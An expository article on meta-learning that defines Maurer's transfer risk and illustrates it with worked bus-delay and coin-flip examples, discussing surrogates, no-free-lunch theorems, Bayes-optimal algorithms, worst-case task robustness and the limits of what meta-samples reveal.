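# Transfer risk: the objective of meta-learning and the surrogates that stand in for it

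## From learning a predictor to choosing a learning algorithm

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning that uses experience of many learning problems to improve how a computer learns new ones. In ordinary machine learning, a person picks the learning algorithm, which then produces a predictor from one dataset. A predictor is a rule for a task such as labeling photographs or forecasting prices. Meta-learning chooses the algorithm itself. The usual motive is a shortage of data. A hospital may hold records on hundreds of diseases but only a handful of patients with each, too few for an algorithm that starts from nothing to learn much. If the problems are similar, an algorithm tuned on some of them may need far fewer examples to learn the next.

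Such tuning should make the transfer risk small. Transfer risk is the algorithm's expected error on a new problem after it has trained on a small dataset from that problem. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it averages over problems that have not yet been seen, so meta-learning methods minimise a surrogate instead.

### Risk, training error and validation

Supervised learning works from examples, each a pair of an input $x$ and its correct output $y$. A task is a probability distribution $\mu$ over such pairs, and a dataset $Z$ consists of $n$ independent draws from it. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gives the example of recognising Mary's face: the inputs are images, and the output is 1 if the image shows Mary and 0 if not. A loss function $\ell$ scores one prediction against the correct output. For yes-or-no questions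 it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for numbers it is often the squared difference. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example:

$$R_\mu(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The learner does not know $\mu$ and so cannot calculate the risk. It can calculate the training error, which is the average loss over the dataset:

$$\hat R_Z(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

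For a predictor fixed in advance, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk. But many algorithms search for a predictor with low training error, and the one they find depends partly on chance features of the sample, so its training error tends to underestimate its risk. In the extreme case, a lookup table stores every training image with its answer and outputs "not Mary" for any other image. Its training error is zero, but it never recognises her in a new photograph.

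Neural networks can behave in much the same way. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained several standard networks on an image dataset whose labels had been replaced with random ones. Training error went to zero, but error on new images stayed at the level of guessing because the labels had no relation to the images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same kind of network also reaches a low training error on the true labels, and in that case does well on new images. So a predictor with near-zero training error can be very good or useless.

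Theory can limit the gap if the algorithm chooses from a restricted class of predictors. Baxter quotes a classical result for yes-or-no problems. Let $d$ be the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way (its VC dimension). Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class has a risk no greater than its training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

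With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, this extra term is about 0.19 for 100,000 examples and about 8.3 for ten. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty for ten examples. The constants are loose, but ten examples would still be a small sample with tighter ones.

The usual remedy is a validation set of examples that the learner keeps out of training and uses only to measure error. Because these examples weren't used to choose the predictor, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs, using 80% for training, 10% for validation during training and 10% for a single test afterwards. The separate test matters because someone who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has again selected partly on luck.

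This works well with thousands of images. Hoppmann and Scholz then alter the example so that there are many kinds of animal but only ten images of each. The same split leaves eight images per animal for training and one each for validation and testing. A cats-versus-horses task has two validation images, so its validation error can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

### Learning algorithms and inductive bias

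Formally, a learning algorithm $A$ is a function that maps a dataset $Z$ to a predictor $A(Z)$. Everything else that affects the result is part of $A$, including the form of the predictor, the starting values of its parameters and the number of training steps. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) uses a single symbol for these assumptions about "how to learn", which ordinary machine learning fixes beforehand and meta-learning adjusts.

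Data alone never determine which predictor an algorithm should return. For example, a smooth curve and a jagged one can both pass through the same five points. Whatever makes an algorithm favour one over the other is its inductive bias. In Baxter's model, the bias is the hypothesis space, the set of predictors the algorithm can choose from, though Baxter notes that how the algorithm searches that space also matters (for instance, whether it stops early).

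No inductive bias is best for every task. *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning* (Maurer, 2005) starts from the No Free Lunch Theorem, under which no algorithm beats another on a uniform average over all learning tasks. In practice, some kinds of task come up often and most never do, so one algorithm can be better than another on average over the tasks that occur, though a different mixture of tasks could reverse the ranking.

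Baxter argues that finding a good bias takes several tasks because the best bias for a single task would be a hypothesis space containing only the right predictor, and finding that space is the same as solving the original problem. With many related tasks, finding a bias becomes a separate problem, since one can look for what the good solutions have in common. Usage of the term "meta-learning" varies, and Hospedales and colleagues also apply it to some methods that tune an algorithm over repeated splits of one dataset.

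### Three things to choose beforehand

Meta-learning usually fixes most of one learning algorithm, called the inner algorithm, and searches only over the part left adjustable, called the meta-parameter.

One candidate for the meta-parameter is a starting point. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and it usually starts from random values. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed learning the starting values $\theta$ instead. On a new task with training error $L$, the inner algorithm takes one step, or a few, of the form

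$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Their method, known as MAML, looks for a $\theta$ from which the adapted parameters $\theta'$ do well on further examples of the task. The starting values themselves need not solve any task.

Meta-learning can also choose a shared representation. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) studies predictors of the form $f(h(x))$, where $h$ is common to all tasks and turns the input into a short list of numbers, and $f$ is a simple task-specific function that turns that list into a prediction. Meta-learning chooses $h$, and the inner algorithm fits $f$. A linear predictor on the raw pixels of a 28 by 28 image has 784 weights to estimate. If $h$ reduces the image to 64 numbers, a linear $f$ has only 64. Baxter's example of a shared representation is a preprocessing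 step that undoes small rotations and shifts of handwritten characters, which makes characters in any alphabet easier to recognise.

The meta-parameter can also be a value towards which the inner algorithm pulls its estimates. Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, consider linear predictors with a weight vector $w$. In its simplest form the inner algorithm minimises

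$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\langle x_i,w\rangle,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-b\|^2.$$

The first term is the training error. The second penalises distance from a vector $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Standard regularisation has $b=0$, and meta-learning looks for a better $b$.

For example, suppose the task is to estimate a new courier's average delivery time $w$, with loss $\frac12(w-y)^2$ for a delivery of $y$ minutes. If $\bar y$ is the average of the deliveries so far, biased regularisation gives the estimate $(\bar y+\lambda b)/(1+\lambda)$. If couriers in general take 20 minutes and the new one's first two deliveries average 26, then $b=20$ and $\lambda=1$ give an estimate of 23. A single gradient step from $\theta=20$ with $\alpha=\frac12$ also gives 23, and the two methods agree in this example whenever $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$. The match is not exact for bigger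 models, but *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning* (Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto, 2020) treats the two together, as methods that suit tasks whose target vectors all lie close to a common one.

A good $b$ helps more when the tasks are closer together. For losses such as the absolute error, the 2019 paper gives a bound on the algorithm's excess error that is proportional to the root-mean-square distance between $b$ and the best weights for each task, provided that $\lambda$ suits the chosen $b$. If couriers' true averages scatter around 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, that distance is 2 from $b=20$ and about 20 from $b=0$, so the bound is about ten times tighter with $b=20$. If half the couriers average 10 minutes and half average 30, the mean is still 20, but every courier is 10 minutes away from it, and the bound is only a little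 over two times tighter.

### One few-shot task: support sets and query sets

Much of the experimental work uses few-shot image classification, and the Omniglot dataset provides the simplest example. Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built each task from $N$ of these characters. The learner gets $k$ labelled drawings of each character and must sort further drawings of the same characters into the $N$ classes. This is an $N$-way $k$-shot task, and guessing gets $1/N$ of the drawings right on average.

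The labelled drawings from which the learner trains are the support set. The further drawings, on which one measures its error, are the query set. In a 20-way one-shot task the support set is just 20 images. (Older papers can mislead here: Maurer notes that Thrun used "support sets" for the whole collection of datasets from many tasks, which Maurer calls the meta-sample.)

A second division separates the tasks used for meta-learning from those used for evaluation. Vinyals and colleagues used 1,200 characters for meta-learning and kept the rest for evaluation, so the evaluation tasks contained only characters that the system had not seen. Query labels from the meta-learning tasks can help to choose the meta-parameter, while those from the evaluation tasks are used only to measure the result.

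Their results on 20-way one-shot tasks show how much inductive bias matters. Each new character came with one labelled drawing, and a simple rule gave each query drawing the label of the most similar support drawing. Only the representation used to measure similarity changed. The rule was right 26.7% of the time with raw pixels, 69.5% with the internal features of a network trained to name the training characters, and 93.8% with matching networks, which learn their features by training on few-shot tasks.

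These figures depend on the distribution of tasks as much as on the algorithm. *Learning to Support* (2018) said that Omniglot had become a poor benchmark because accuracies on it were so high. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who had helped to create the dataset, replied in effect that researchers had made the tasks easier. The popular version mixes characters from different alphabets, whereas the original draws all 20 from one alphabet, so they look more alike. Prototypical networks, a close relative of matching networks, had an error rate of 4.0% on the popular version and 13.7% on the original, which also allows fewer characters for meta-learning. With only five alphabets to learn from, the error rate rose to about 30%. People's error rate on the original tasks is at most 4.5%.

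### Good on these tasks, or on the next ones

Multi-task learning is easy to confuse with meta-learning because both train on several related tasks and can share the same computation. Maurer and colleagues choose a representation $h$ and a function for each of $T$ observed tasks, $f_1,\dots,f_T$, to minimise the average training error. A multi-task learner keeps $h$ and all the functions, and applies each $f_t$ to new examples of task $t$, whereas a meta-learner keeps only $h$ and fits a new $f$ when a new task arrives. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) makes the same distinction between good predictions on the tasks used in training and good predictions on future tasks.

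A representation can work well on the training tasks and fail on new ones. For example, one with 1,200 outputs, each detecting one of the 1,200 training characters, would serve those characters very well, but an unseen character might trigger none of the detectors. Like the lookup table, this representation has memorised its training data, but it has memorised tasks instead of images. Hospedales and colleagues call this problem meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few tasks to learn from. Baxter regards adjusting a bias to suit a fixed set of tasks as ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis space.

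### A short history

Hospedales and colleagues date meta-learning to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described neural networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Proposals to train such systems by gradient descent followed in 1991. Later in the 1990s, Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's book *Learning to Learn* helped establish the term, and Thrun gave it a working definition: performance on a family of tasks should improve with the number of tasks seen. Baxter supplied the probabilistic setting, in which tasks are drawn at random from an environment, a probability distribution over tasks. The observed tasks are therefore a sample from which one can generalise to others. In an early experiment, Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and used it unchanged to learn 2,600 more.

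Baxter scored a hypothesis space by the best predictor it contains for each task. Enlarging the space therefore never worsens its score, even if no learner could find the best predictor from ten examples. In 2005, Maurer defined the transfer risk, which scores an algorithm by the predictor it returns from a limited dataset.

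## The definition of transfer risk

Under Maurer's definition, a learning algorithm's score is the average result of an experiment in which one draws a task, draws a dataset from that task, trains the algorithm on the dataset, and tests the resulting predictor on a fresh example from the same task.

Suppose a bus company wants to predict delays in minutes. Each route is a task, and each example is the delay $y$ of one journey. There is no input, so a predictor is just a number. On a route with average delay $m$, single journeys scatter around $m$ with variance 4. The averages themselves vary from route to route, with mean 5 and variance 1. A new route comes with $n=4$ recorded journeys, whose average is $\bar y$, and the inner algorithm predicts

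$$(1-w)h+w\bar y.$$

This is the biased regularisation from the courier example, with $h$ in place of $b$ and $w$ in place of $1/(1+\lambda)$. The meta-parameter is the pair $(h, w)$. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual delays.

### One expectation at a time

Start with one route and a fixed prediction $c$. The risk is $4+(m-c)^2$. The 4 is noise, which no predictor can remove.

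But the algorithm's prediction isn't fixed, because it depends on which four journeys happen to be in the dataset $Z$. Averaging over datasets from the same route $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu^n}R_\mu(A(Z))=4+(1-w)^2(m-h)^2+w^2\,\frac{4}{n}.$$

The middle term is the error from pulling towards $h$ when the true average is $m$. The last is the error from sampling variation, since the average of $n$ journeys has variance $4/n$. The whole expression measures how well the algorithm suits one route.

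The remaining average is over routes. If $\rho$ is the environment, the transfer risk of $A$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\;\ell\big(A(Z)(x),y\big).$$

For the buses, the average of $(m-h)^2$ over routes is $1+(5-h)^2$, so

$$\mathcal{E}_n=4+(1-w)^2\big(1+(5-h)^2\big)+w^2\,\frac{4}{n}.$$

With $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$, the transfer risk is 4.5. With $w=1$, the algorithm ignores $h$ and predicts the sample mean, and the transfer risk is 5. With $h=0$ and $w=\frac12$, it is 10.75, because the algorithm pulls every estimate halfway toward zero delay when most routes run about five minutes late. So a badly chosen meta-parameter can be much worse than no meta-learning. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021) formulates meta-learning as a search over a family of algorithms for the one with the lowest transfer risk.

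The four recorded journeys in the dataset help predict the test journey only because it comes from the same route as they do. Two journeys on one randomly drawn route each have variance 5, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.2. If the test journey came from a different route, the recorded journeys would be useless and the best prediction would always be 5.

*A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2021) uses "transfer risk" slightly differently, for the expected error given the datasets already observed, including the new task's own. Averaging this quantity over the datasets that a new task might produce gives Maurer's transfer risk, except that the paper also treats the inputs as fixed.

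### The size of the dataset

Denevi and colleagues write $n$ into the symbol for the transfer risk, and with good reason. Here is the transfer risk for the buses with $h=5$ and three dataset sizes:

| Journeys per route | Always predict 5 ($w=0$) | $w=\frac12$ | Sample mean ($w=1$) | Best $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.25 | 8 | 4.80 ($w=0.2$) |
| 4 | 5 | 4.50 | 5 | 4.50 ($w=0.5$) |
| 16 | 5 | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.20 ($w=0.8$) |

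The setting $w=\frac12$ is best for four journeys. With one journey it is worse than ignoring the data, and with sixteen it is worse than the plain sample mean. An algorithm tuned on tasks with few examples may therefore be wrongly tuned for tasks with many, even if the environment is the same.

The best weight is $w=n/(n+4)$. An algorithm that computes $w$ this way from the size of its dataset is best for every $n$, so the problem comes from holding $w$ fixed. In the notation of biased regularisation, the rule is $\lambda=4/n$, a penalty that weakens as $n$ grows. The penalty Denevi and colleagues use in their bound also weakens, but more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

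If tasks come with different amounts of data, one can draw $n$ along with the task and average over both, as Denevi and colleagues note. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, average over every dataset size from 1 to a maximum. They study in-context learning, in which a trained network takes the examples as part of its input and predicts the next answer without changing its parameters. The same network must therefore handle all those sizes.

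### Baxter's criterion

Baxter had scored a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ rather than an algorithm:

$$\operatorname{er}_\rho(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\,\inf_{f\in\mathcal{H}}R_\mu(f).$$

There is no dataset in the formula and no $n$.

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all numbers, the best predictor for a route with average delay $m$ is $m$ itself, with risk 4, so the space scores 4. A space containing only the number 5 scores 5, so the larger space is better by Baxter's criterion. But if only a single journey is available from each new route, minimising training error over the larger space means predicting that journey's delay, which has a transfer risk of 8, compared with 5 for the one-element space.

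The criterion also gives the same score for every setting of $h$. The algorithm can return any number whether it pulls towards 5 or towards 0, so the hypothesis space is the same and the score is 4 in both cases. But with $w=\frac12$ and four journeys, the transfer risks are 4.5 and 10.75 respectively. Much of what current methods tune, such as starting points and regularisation, similarly affects which predictor the algorithm finds without changing the set of available predictors.

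Baxter has a separate theorem on how many examples a new task needs once the learner has chosen $\mathcal{H}$. The number grows with the logarithm of a measure of the size of $\mathcal{H}$. Maurer connects the two criteria by showing that the transfer risk of an algorithm that minimises training error over $\mathcal{H}$ is at least $\operatorname{er}_\rho(\mathcal{H})$. An upper bound on this transfer risk is therefore also an upper bound on Baxter's quantity. The converse fails because, for the space of all numbers, Baxter's quantity is 4 and the transfer risk is 8.

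### Why there has to be an environment

The outermost average needs a distribution over tasks, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that we can't avoid choosing one by treating all tasks alike. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version that readers can check by counting. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

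When every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how odd this assumption is with an example in which a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

The theorem applies to the 0/1 loss on inputs outside the training set, whereas the fresh example in Maurer's formula may repeat an input that the algorithm has already seen. An algorithm that stores its training data does better on these repeats, but they are rare when there are many possible inputs. In a uniform environment with yes-or-no labels, every algorithm therefore has a transfer risk close to one half, and minimising it would be pointless.

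Maurer replies that real environments are far from uniform, so there is something to optimise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and argues that real problems share much structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, doesn't think non-uniformity settles much. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems, and that a non-uniform distribution can favour any algorithm. For example, if the bus route averages had variance 4 instead of 1, the environment would still be far from uniform, but the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$ would have a transfer risk of 5.25 and do worse than the sample mean, whose risk would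 stay at 5.

So Maurer's reply depends on its other claim, that a learner can learn about the environment from the tasks it observes. Wolpert similarly suggests running search algorithms on a random sample of real problems to learn which algorithms suit the problems that come up.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the more basic objection that there is no reason to accept a uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also doubt that a probability distribution over learning problems has a clear meaning. That doubt also applies to Maurer's definition. For Omniglot, the environment is the procedure researchers use to make each task by picking characters at random. For the diseases in a hospital's records, the environment is a modelling assumption, because nobody sampled the tasks from a distribution.

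Still, some weighting of tasks is hard to do without. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves defend a weaker theorem, which needs no uniform distribution. It says that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. For example, no algorithm can beat always predicting 5 on a route that averages five minutes, but that same prediction does badly on a route that averages fifteen. To call one algorithm better than another overall, we have to decide how much each kind of route counts, and the environment is one way to decide.

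### The best algorithm for a known environment

Someone who knew the environment could write down the algorithm with the lowest possible transfer risk. If one repeated Maurer's experiment many times and grouped the repetitions by dataset, the tasks within the group for a dataset $Z$ would still differ. Their distribution would be the posterior over tasks given $Z$, with the environment as the prior. The transfer risk is the average loss over all the groups, and one can choose the prediction for each group separately. So the best algorithm makes, for each dataset, the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

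For squared loss that prediction is the posterior mean,

$$A^*(Z)(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,Z].$$

The result is classical, and Wakayama and Suzuki use it to identify what a network trained for in-context learning should approximate. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains that when the output is a probability forecast and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the minimiser is the Bayesian predictive distribution. This distribution averages the forecasts under each possible task, weighted by the task's probability given the data.

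If route averages and journey noise both follow normal distributions, the formula that Konobeev and colleagues give for the posterior mean reduces to

$$A^*(Z)=\frac{4\cdot5+n\bar y}{4+n}.$$

The prediction gives the environment's mean as much weight as four journeys, so at $n=4$ it is $(5+\bar y)/2$. This is the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$. Its transfer risk of 4.5 is therefore the lowest that any algorithm can reach in this environment.

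The normal distribution matters here because the best algorithm depends on the whole distribution of the route averages, while the transfer risk of the family $(1-w)h+w\bar y$ depends only on their mean and variance. Suppose half the routes average exactly 4 minutes and half exactly 6. The mean is still 5 and the variance is still 1, so $h=5$ with $w=\frac12$ still gives a transfer risk of 4.5. But the posterior mean for four journeys with normal noise is now $5+\tanh(\bar y-5)$, which levels off at 4 and 6 because no route average lies outside that range. Its transfer risk is about 4.45, slightly lower than any choice of $h$ and $w$ can achieve.

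This gives meta-learning a target, but one that is out of reach in practice because the environment is unknown and the observed datasets don't fully determine it. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) describes a fully Bayesian approach to this uncertainty. It starts with a prior over possible environments, updates it on the meta-sample and the new task's dataset, and then forms a posterior for the new task within each environment that remains plausible. This still requires choosing a prior, but over environments instead of tasks. Exact posteriors are also usually intractable for large models. *Meta Learning as Bayes Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that many methods use approximate posteriors that don't change with the dataset as they should, and so lose the guarantee of optimality.

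### Excess transfer risk

Transfer risk includes noise, which can make an algorithm look worse than it is. For example, noise might account for 4 of a transfer risk of 4.5. Theorists therefore subtract a benchmark and study the difference, called the excess transfer risk. They subtract different benchmarks, so the same algorithm can look good or bad depending on which one is used.

Denevi and colleagues use as their benchmark the risk of the best predictor for each task, averaged over tasks. For the buses, this benchmark is 4, because the best prediction for each route is its true average. The sample mean of four journeys has transfer risk 5, so its excess is 1. No algorithm can bring this excess to zero with four journeys unless the routes are so alike, or so easy to tell apart, that four journeys are enough to determine the best prediction for each.

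The sample mean has an excess of 0.5 over the Bayes-optimal algorithm, whose transfer risk is 4.5. The benchmark can also be the best algorithm in a restricted family. If $h$ is fixed at 0 and only $w$ can vary, the best algorithm has $w=26/27$ and a transfer risk of about 4.96, so the excess of the sample mean is only about 0.04. A theorem that guarantees a small excess over the best algorithm in a family is therefore of little use if every algorithm in the family has a high transfer risk.

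For squared loss, Wakayama and Suzuki split the risk into the posterior variance, which remains even for the best algorithm, and a "Bayes gap", the average squared difference between an algorithm's predictions and those of the best one. Their risk excludes noise because they compare predictions with the true function. At $n=4$ the posterior variance for the buses is 0.5. The algorithm with $h=0$ and $w=\frac12$ always predicts 2.5 minutes less than the best algorithm, so its Bayes gap is 6.25. Adding the noise variance of 4 gives a transfer risk of $4+0.5+6.25=10.75$. Better meta-learning can reduce only the Bayes gap, and it takes more journeys from the new route to reduce the posterior variance.

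With plenty of data per task, the choice of algorithm hardly matters. Given 100 journeys, the sample mean has a transfer risk of 4.040 and the best algorithm has 4.038.

Excess transfer risk differs from the generalisation gap, which is the difference between an algorithm's transfer risk and its measured error on the observed tasks. Konobeev and colleagues complain that early theory bounded the gap but left open how much meta-learning helps. For example, an algorithm that always predicts zero delay has a transfer risk of 30, but its gap is tiny because its measured error over many observed routes will be close to 30.

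### What an average hides

The transfer risk is one number for the whole environment, and very different results on individual tasks can produce the same number. Suppose 99% of routes average exactly 5 minutes late, and the remaining 1% are split equally between routes that average 15 minutes late and routes that average 5 minutes early. The mean is 5 and the variance 1, as before, so the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$ still has a transfer risk of 4.5. Its expected loss is now 4.25 on the 99% and 29.25 on the other 1%, while the sample mean has an expected loss of 5 on every route. Someone who minimises the transfer risk will choose the first algorithm, and passengers on the other 1% of routes will get far worse predictions than the sample mean would give them.

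Baxter noted that a low average loss "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks", and used Markov's inequality to bound how common such tasks can be. If the loss is never negative, the probability that a task's expected loss is at least $\gamma$ is at most the average divided by $\gamma$. So if the average error rate is 5%, at most one task in ten can have an error rate of 50% or more. That bound is enough for some purposes, but in a medical application it would be unacceptable to diagnose one disease in ten no better than a coin toss.

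This also happens in experiments. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) trained MAML, which learns a starting point for gradient descent, on 20-way one-shot tasks from 25 Omniglot alphabets. All 20 characters in a task came from the same alphabet, and every possible set of 20 characters was equally likely. An alphabet with 20 characters yields one such set, while an alphabet with 40 yields about 138 billion, so the largest alphabets made up nearly the whole environment. MAML's accuracy on the training alphabets was 99.2% under this weighting, but 76.5% when each alphabet was weighted equally and 33.9% on the worst alphabet.

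Collins and colleagues then trained a version that minimises the loss on whichever alphabet is currently worst. Its weighted accuracy was lower, at 92.2%, but its accuracy on the worst training alphabet was 82.4%. On 20 new alphabets, weighted equally, it averaged 74.3%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary MAML. Part of that gain comes from the change of weights between training and evaluation, so it doesn't show that the worst case is always the better objective. On 5-way tasks, where the original weights were more even, the two methods had similar average accuracy on the new alphabets (93.1% and 93.5%), and the new version was nearly three points better on the worst new alphabet.

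If the environment's weights were badly chosen, giving each alphabet equal weight could produce a sensible average. Reweighting doesn't help when the rare tasks really are rare and a failure on them is still unacceptable.

The average over only the worst tasks, say the worst tenth, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Statisticians call it the conditional value at risk. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) trains with it because poor adaptation to a few tasks can be catastrophic where risks are high. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) does the same for learning models of dynamic systems, and *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports it for control tasks. In the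 environment with the odd routes, the average over the worst tenth is 6.75 for the algorithm with $h=5$ and $w=\frac12$ and 5 for the sample mean, so the ranking reverses. If a route could have any average delay, the sample mean would have the best worst case in the family, since for any other $w$ the expected loss grows without limit as $m$ moves away from $h$. In the original environment, using the sample mean for this protection raises transfer risk by 0.5.

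## What the observed datasets leave undetermined

The formula for the transfer risks in the bus example uses the mean delay in the environment, the variance between routes and the variance of single journeys. The bus company knows none of these. It has a meta-sample, say ten routes with four recorded journeys each, and must choose $h$ and $w$ from those forty numbers.

Ten routes are a small sample of all routes. If the company sets $h$ to the average of its forty delays, the error in $h$ as an estimate of the true mean of 5 has variance $(1+4/4)/10=0.2$. With $w=\frac12$, this error adds 0.05 to the transfer risk on average. With a hundred routes it adds 0.005, so the addition shrinks as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

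Four journeys also give only a rough estimate of any one route's average. The observed route averages have variance 2, of which 1 comes from real differences between routes and 1 from sampling variation. Attributing all of it to real differences would double the estimated variance between routes. The company can estimate the sampling part from the spread of journeys within each route and subtract it. With many routes, it can learn how much routes differ without learning any single route's average accurately.

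However many routes there are, scoring an algorithm that trains on four journeys requires a fifth journey from the same route as a test. Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning To Learn Around A Common Mean* that they cannot minimise the transfer risk directly because they "would need a further test point". They instead train on some of the examples and test on the others, which measures how the algorithm performs when trained on a smaller dataset.

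### One flip per coin

Suppose each task is a coin and the aim is to predict its next flip. In one environment every coin is fair, and in another half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. A meta-learner gets a single flip from each of a million coins. In both environments each flip has an even chance of being heads, independently of the others, so the two meta-samples have the same distribution and no statistical test on them can distinguish the environments.

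Suppose an algorithm trains on one flip of a coin and predicts that the next will be the same. It is wrong half the time among the fair coins and never among the fixed coins, so its transfer risk is 0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The million flips give no reason to believe one figure over the other, and a billion flips from a billion coins would not either.

Every value in between is possible too. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, this algorithm errs with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ has mean $\frac12$ and variance $V$ across the environment, the transfer risk is

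$$\frac12-2V.$$

Single flips reveal the mean of $p$ but nothing about $V$, which can be anything from 0 to $\frac14$.

A second flip of each coin shows whether the coins are fair or fixed. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses two flips per coin to show how much can be learned from a large population. If HH, HT, TH and TT each turn up for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because any real variation in $p$ would produce more matching pairs. With the fixed coins, the two flips always match. The fraction of coins whose flips differ is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's transfer risk, since the first flip can serve as the training example and the second as the test.

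Some algorithms don't have this problem. "Always predict heads" needs no training data, so single flips are enough to measure its transfer risk, which is 0.5 in both environments.

### Why $n$ examples are one too few

The same argument works for any dataset size. Drawing a task and then $n$ examples from it produces a random dataset, and Maurer calls the distribution of such datasets the induced distribution. The meta-sample consists of $T$ independent draws from this distribution, so even with unlimited tasks, a meta-learner could learn at most the induced distribution for $n$ examples. The transfer risk at $n$ is an average over $n+1$ examples from the same task, $n$ for training and one for testing. Two environments can have the same induced distribution for $n$ examples but different ones for $n+1$.

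Maurer makes a similar distinction in the theory. Standard results can predict the average value of an estimator, such as the training error, on future datasets of the same size. Maurer warns that turning this prediction into a bound on the transfer risk requires a separate argument.

The missing example can change which algorithm is best as well as the score. Consider two more environments, this time with two flips from each coin:

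- In environment A, two-thirds of the coins land heads a quarter of the time, and the rest always land heads.
- In environment B, two-thirds of the coins land heads three-quarters of the time, and the rest always land tails.

In both A and B, three-eighths of the coins give two heads when flipped twice, three-eighths give two tails, and a quarter give one of each. Two-flip datasets from A and B therefore have the same distribution. But suppose a new coin lands heads once and tails once. In A, it can't be one of the coins that always land heads, so it must be one that lands heads a quarter of the time, and the best prediction for the next flip is tails. In B, the best prediction is heads, by the same reasoning.

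An algorithm that predicts a repeat after two matching flips and tails after a mixed pair has a transfer risk of 0.1875 in A and 0.3125 in B. If it predicts heads after a mixed pair instead, the two risks swap. No number of two-flip datasets can show which version to use, but enough three-flip datasets would.

Tian and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for coins. With $t$ flips per coin, the data depend on the environment only through its first $t$ moments, the averages of $p,p^2,\dots,p^t$. For every $t$, some environments share these moments but differ in the next one, so any method of estimating the distribution of $p$ has an expected error above $1/(4t)$ in some environment, however many coins it uses. Error here means the smallest average distance the estimated probabilities must be shifted to match the true distribution. In one of their examples, a dataset records whether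 each of a million people had flu in each of the past five years. With $t=5$, the bound is 0.05 for a population of any size.

They also show how much pooling helps. Using each person's observed frequency directly gives an error of order $1/\sqrt t$, while matching the estimated moments gives order $1/t$ if there are enough people. A large $T$ therefore compensates for much of the noise in each task, but it can't recover the moments that $t$ flips leave undetermined.

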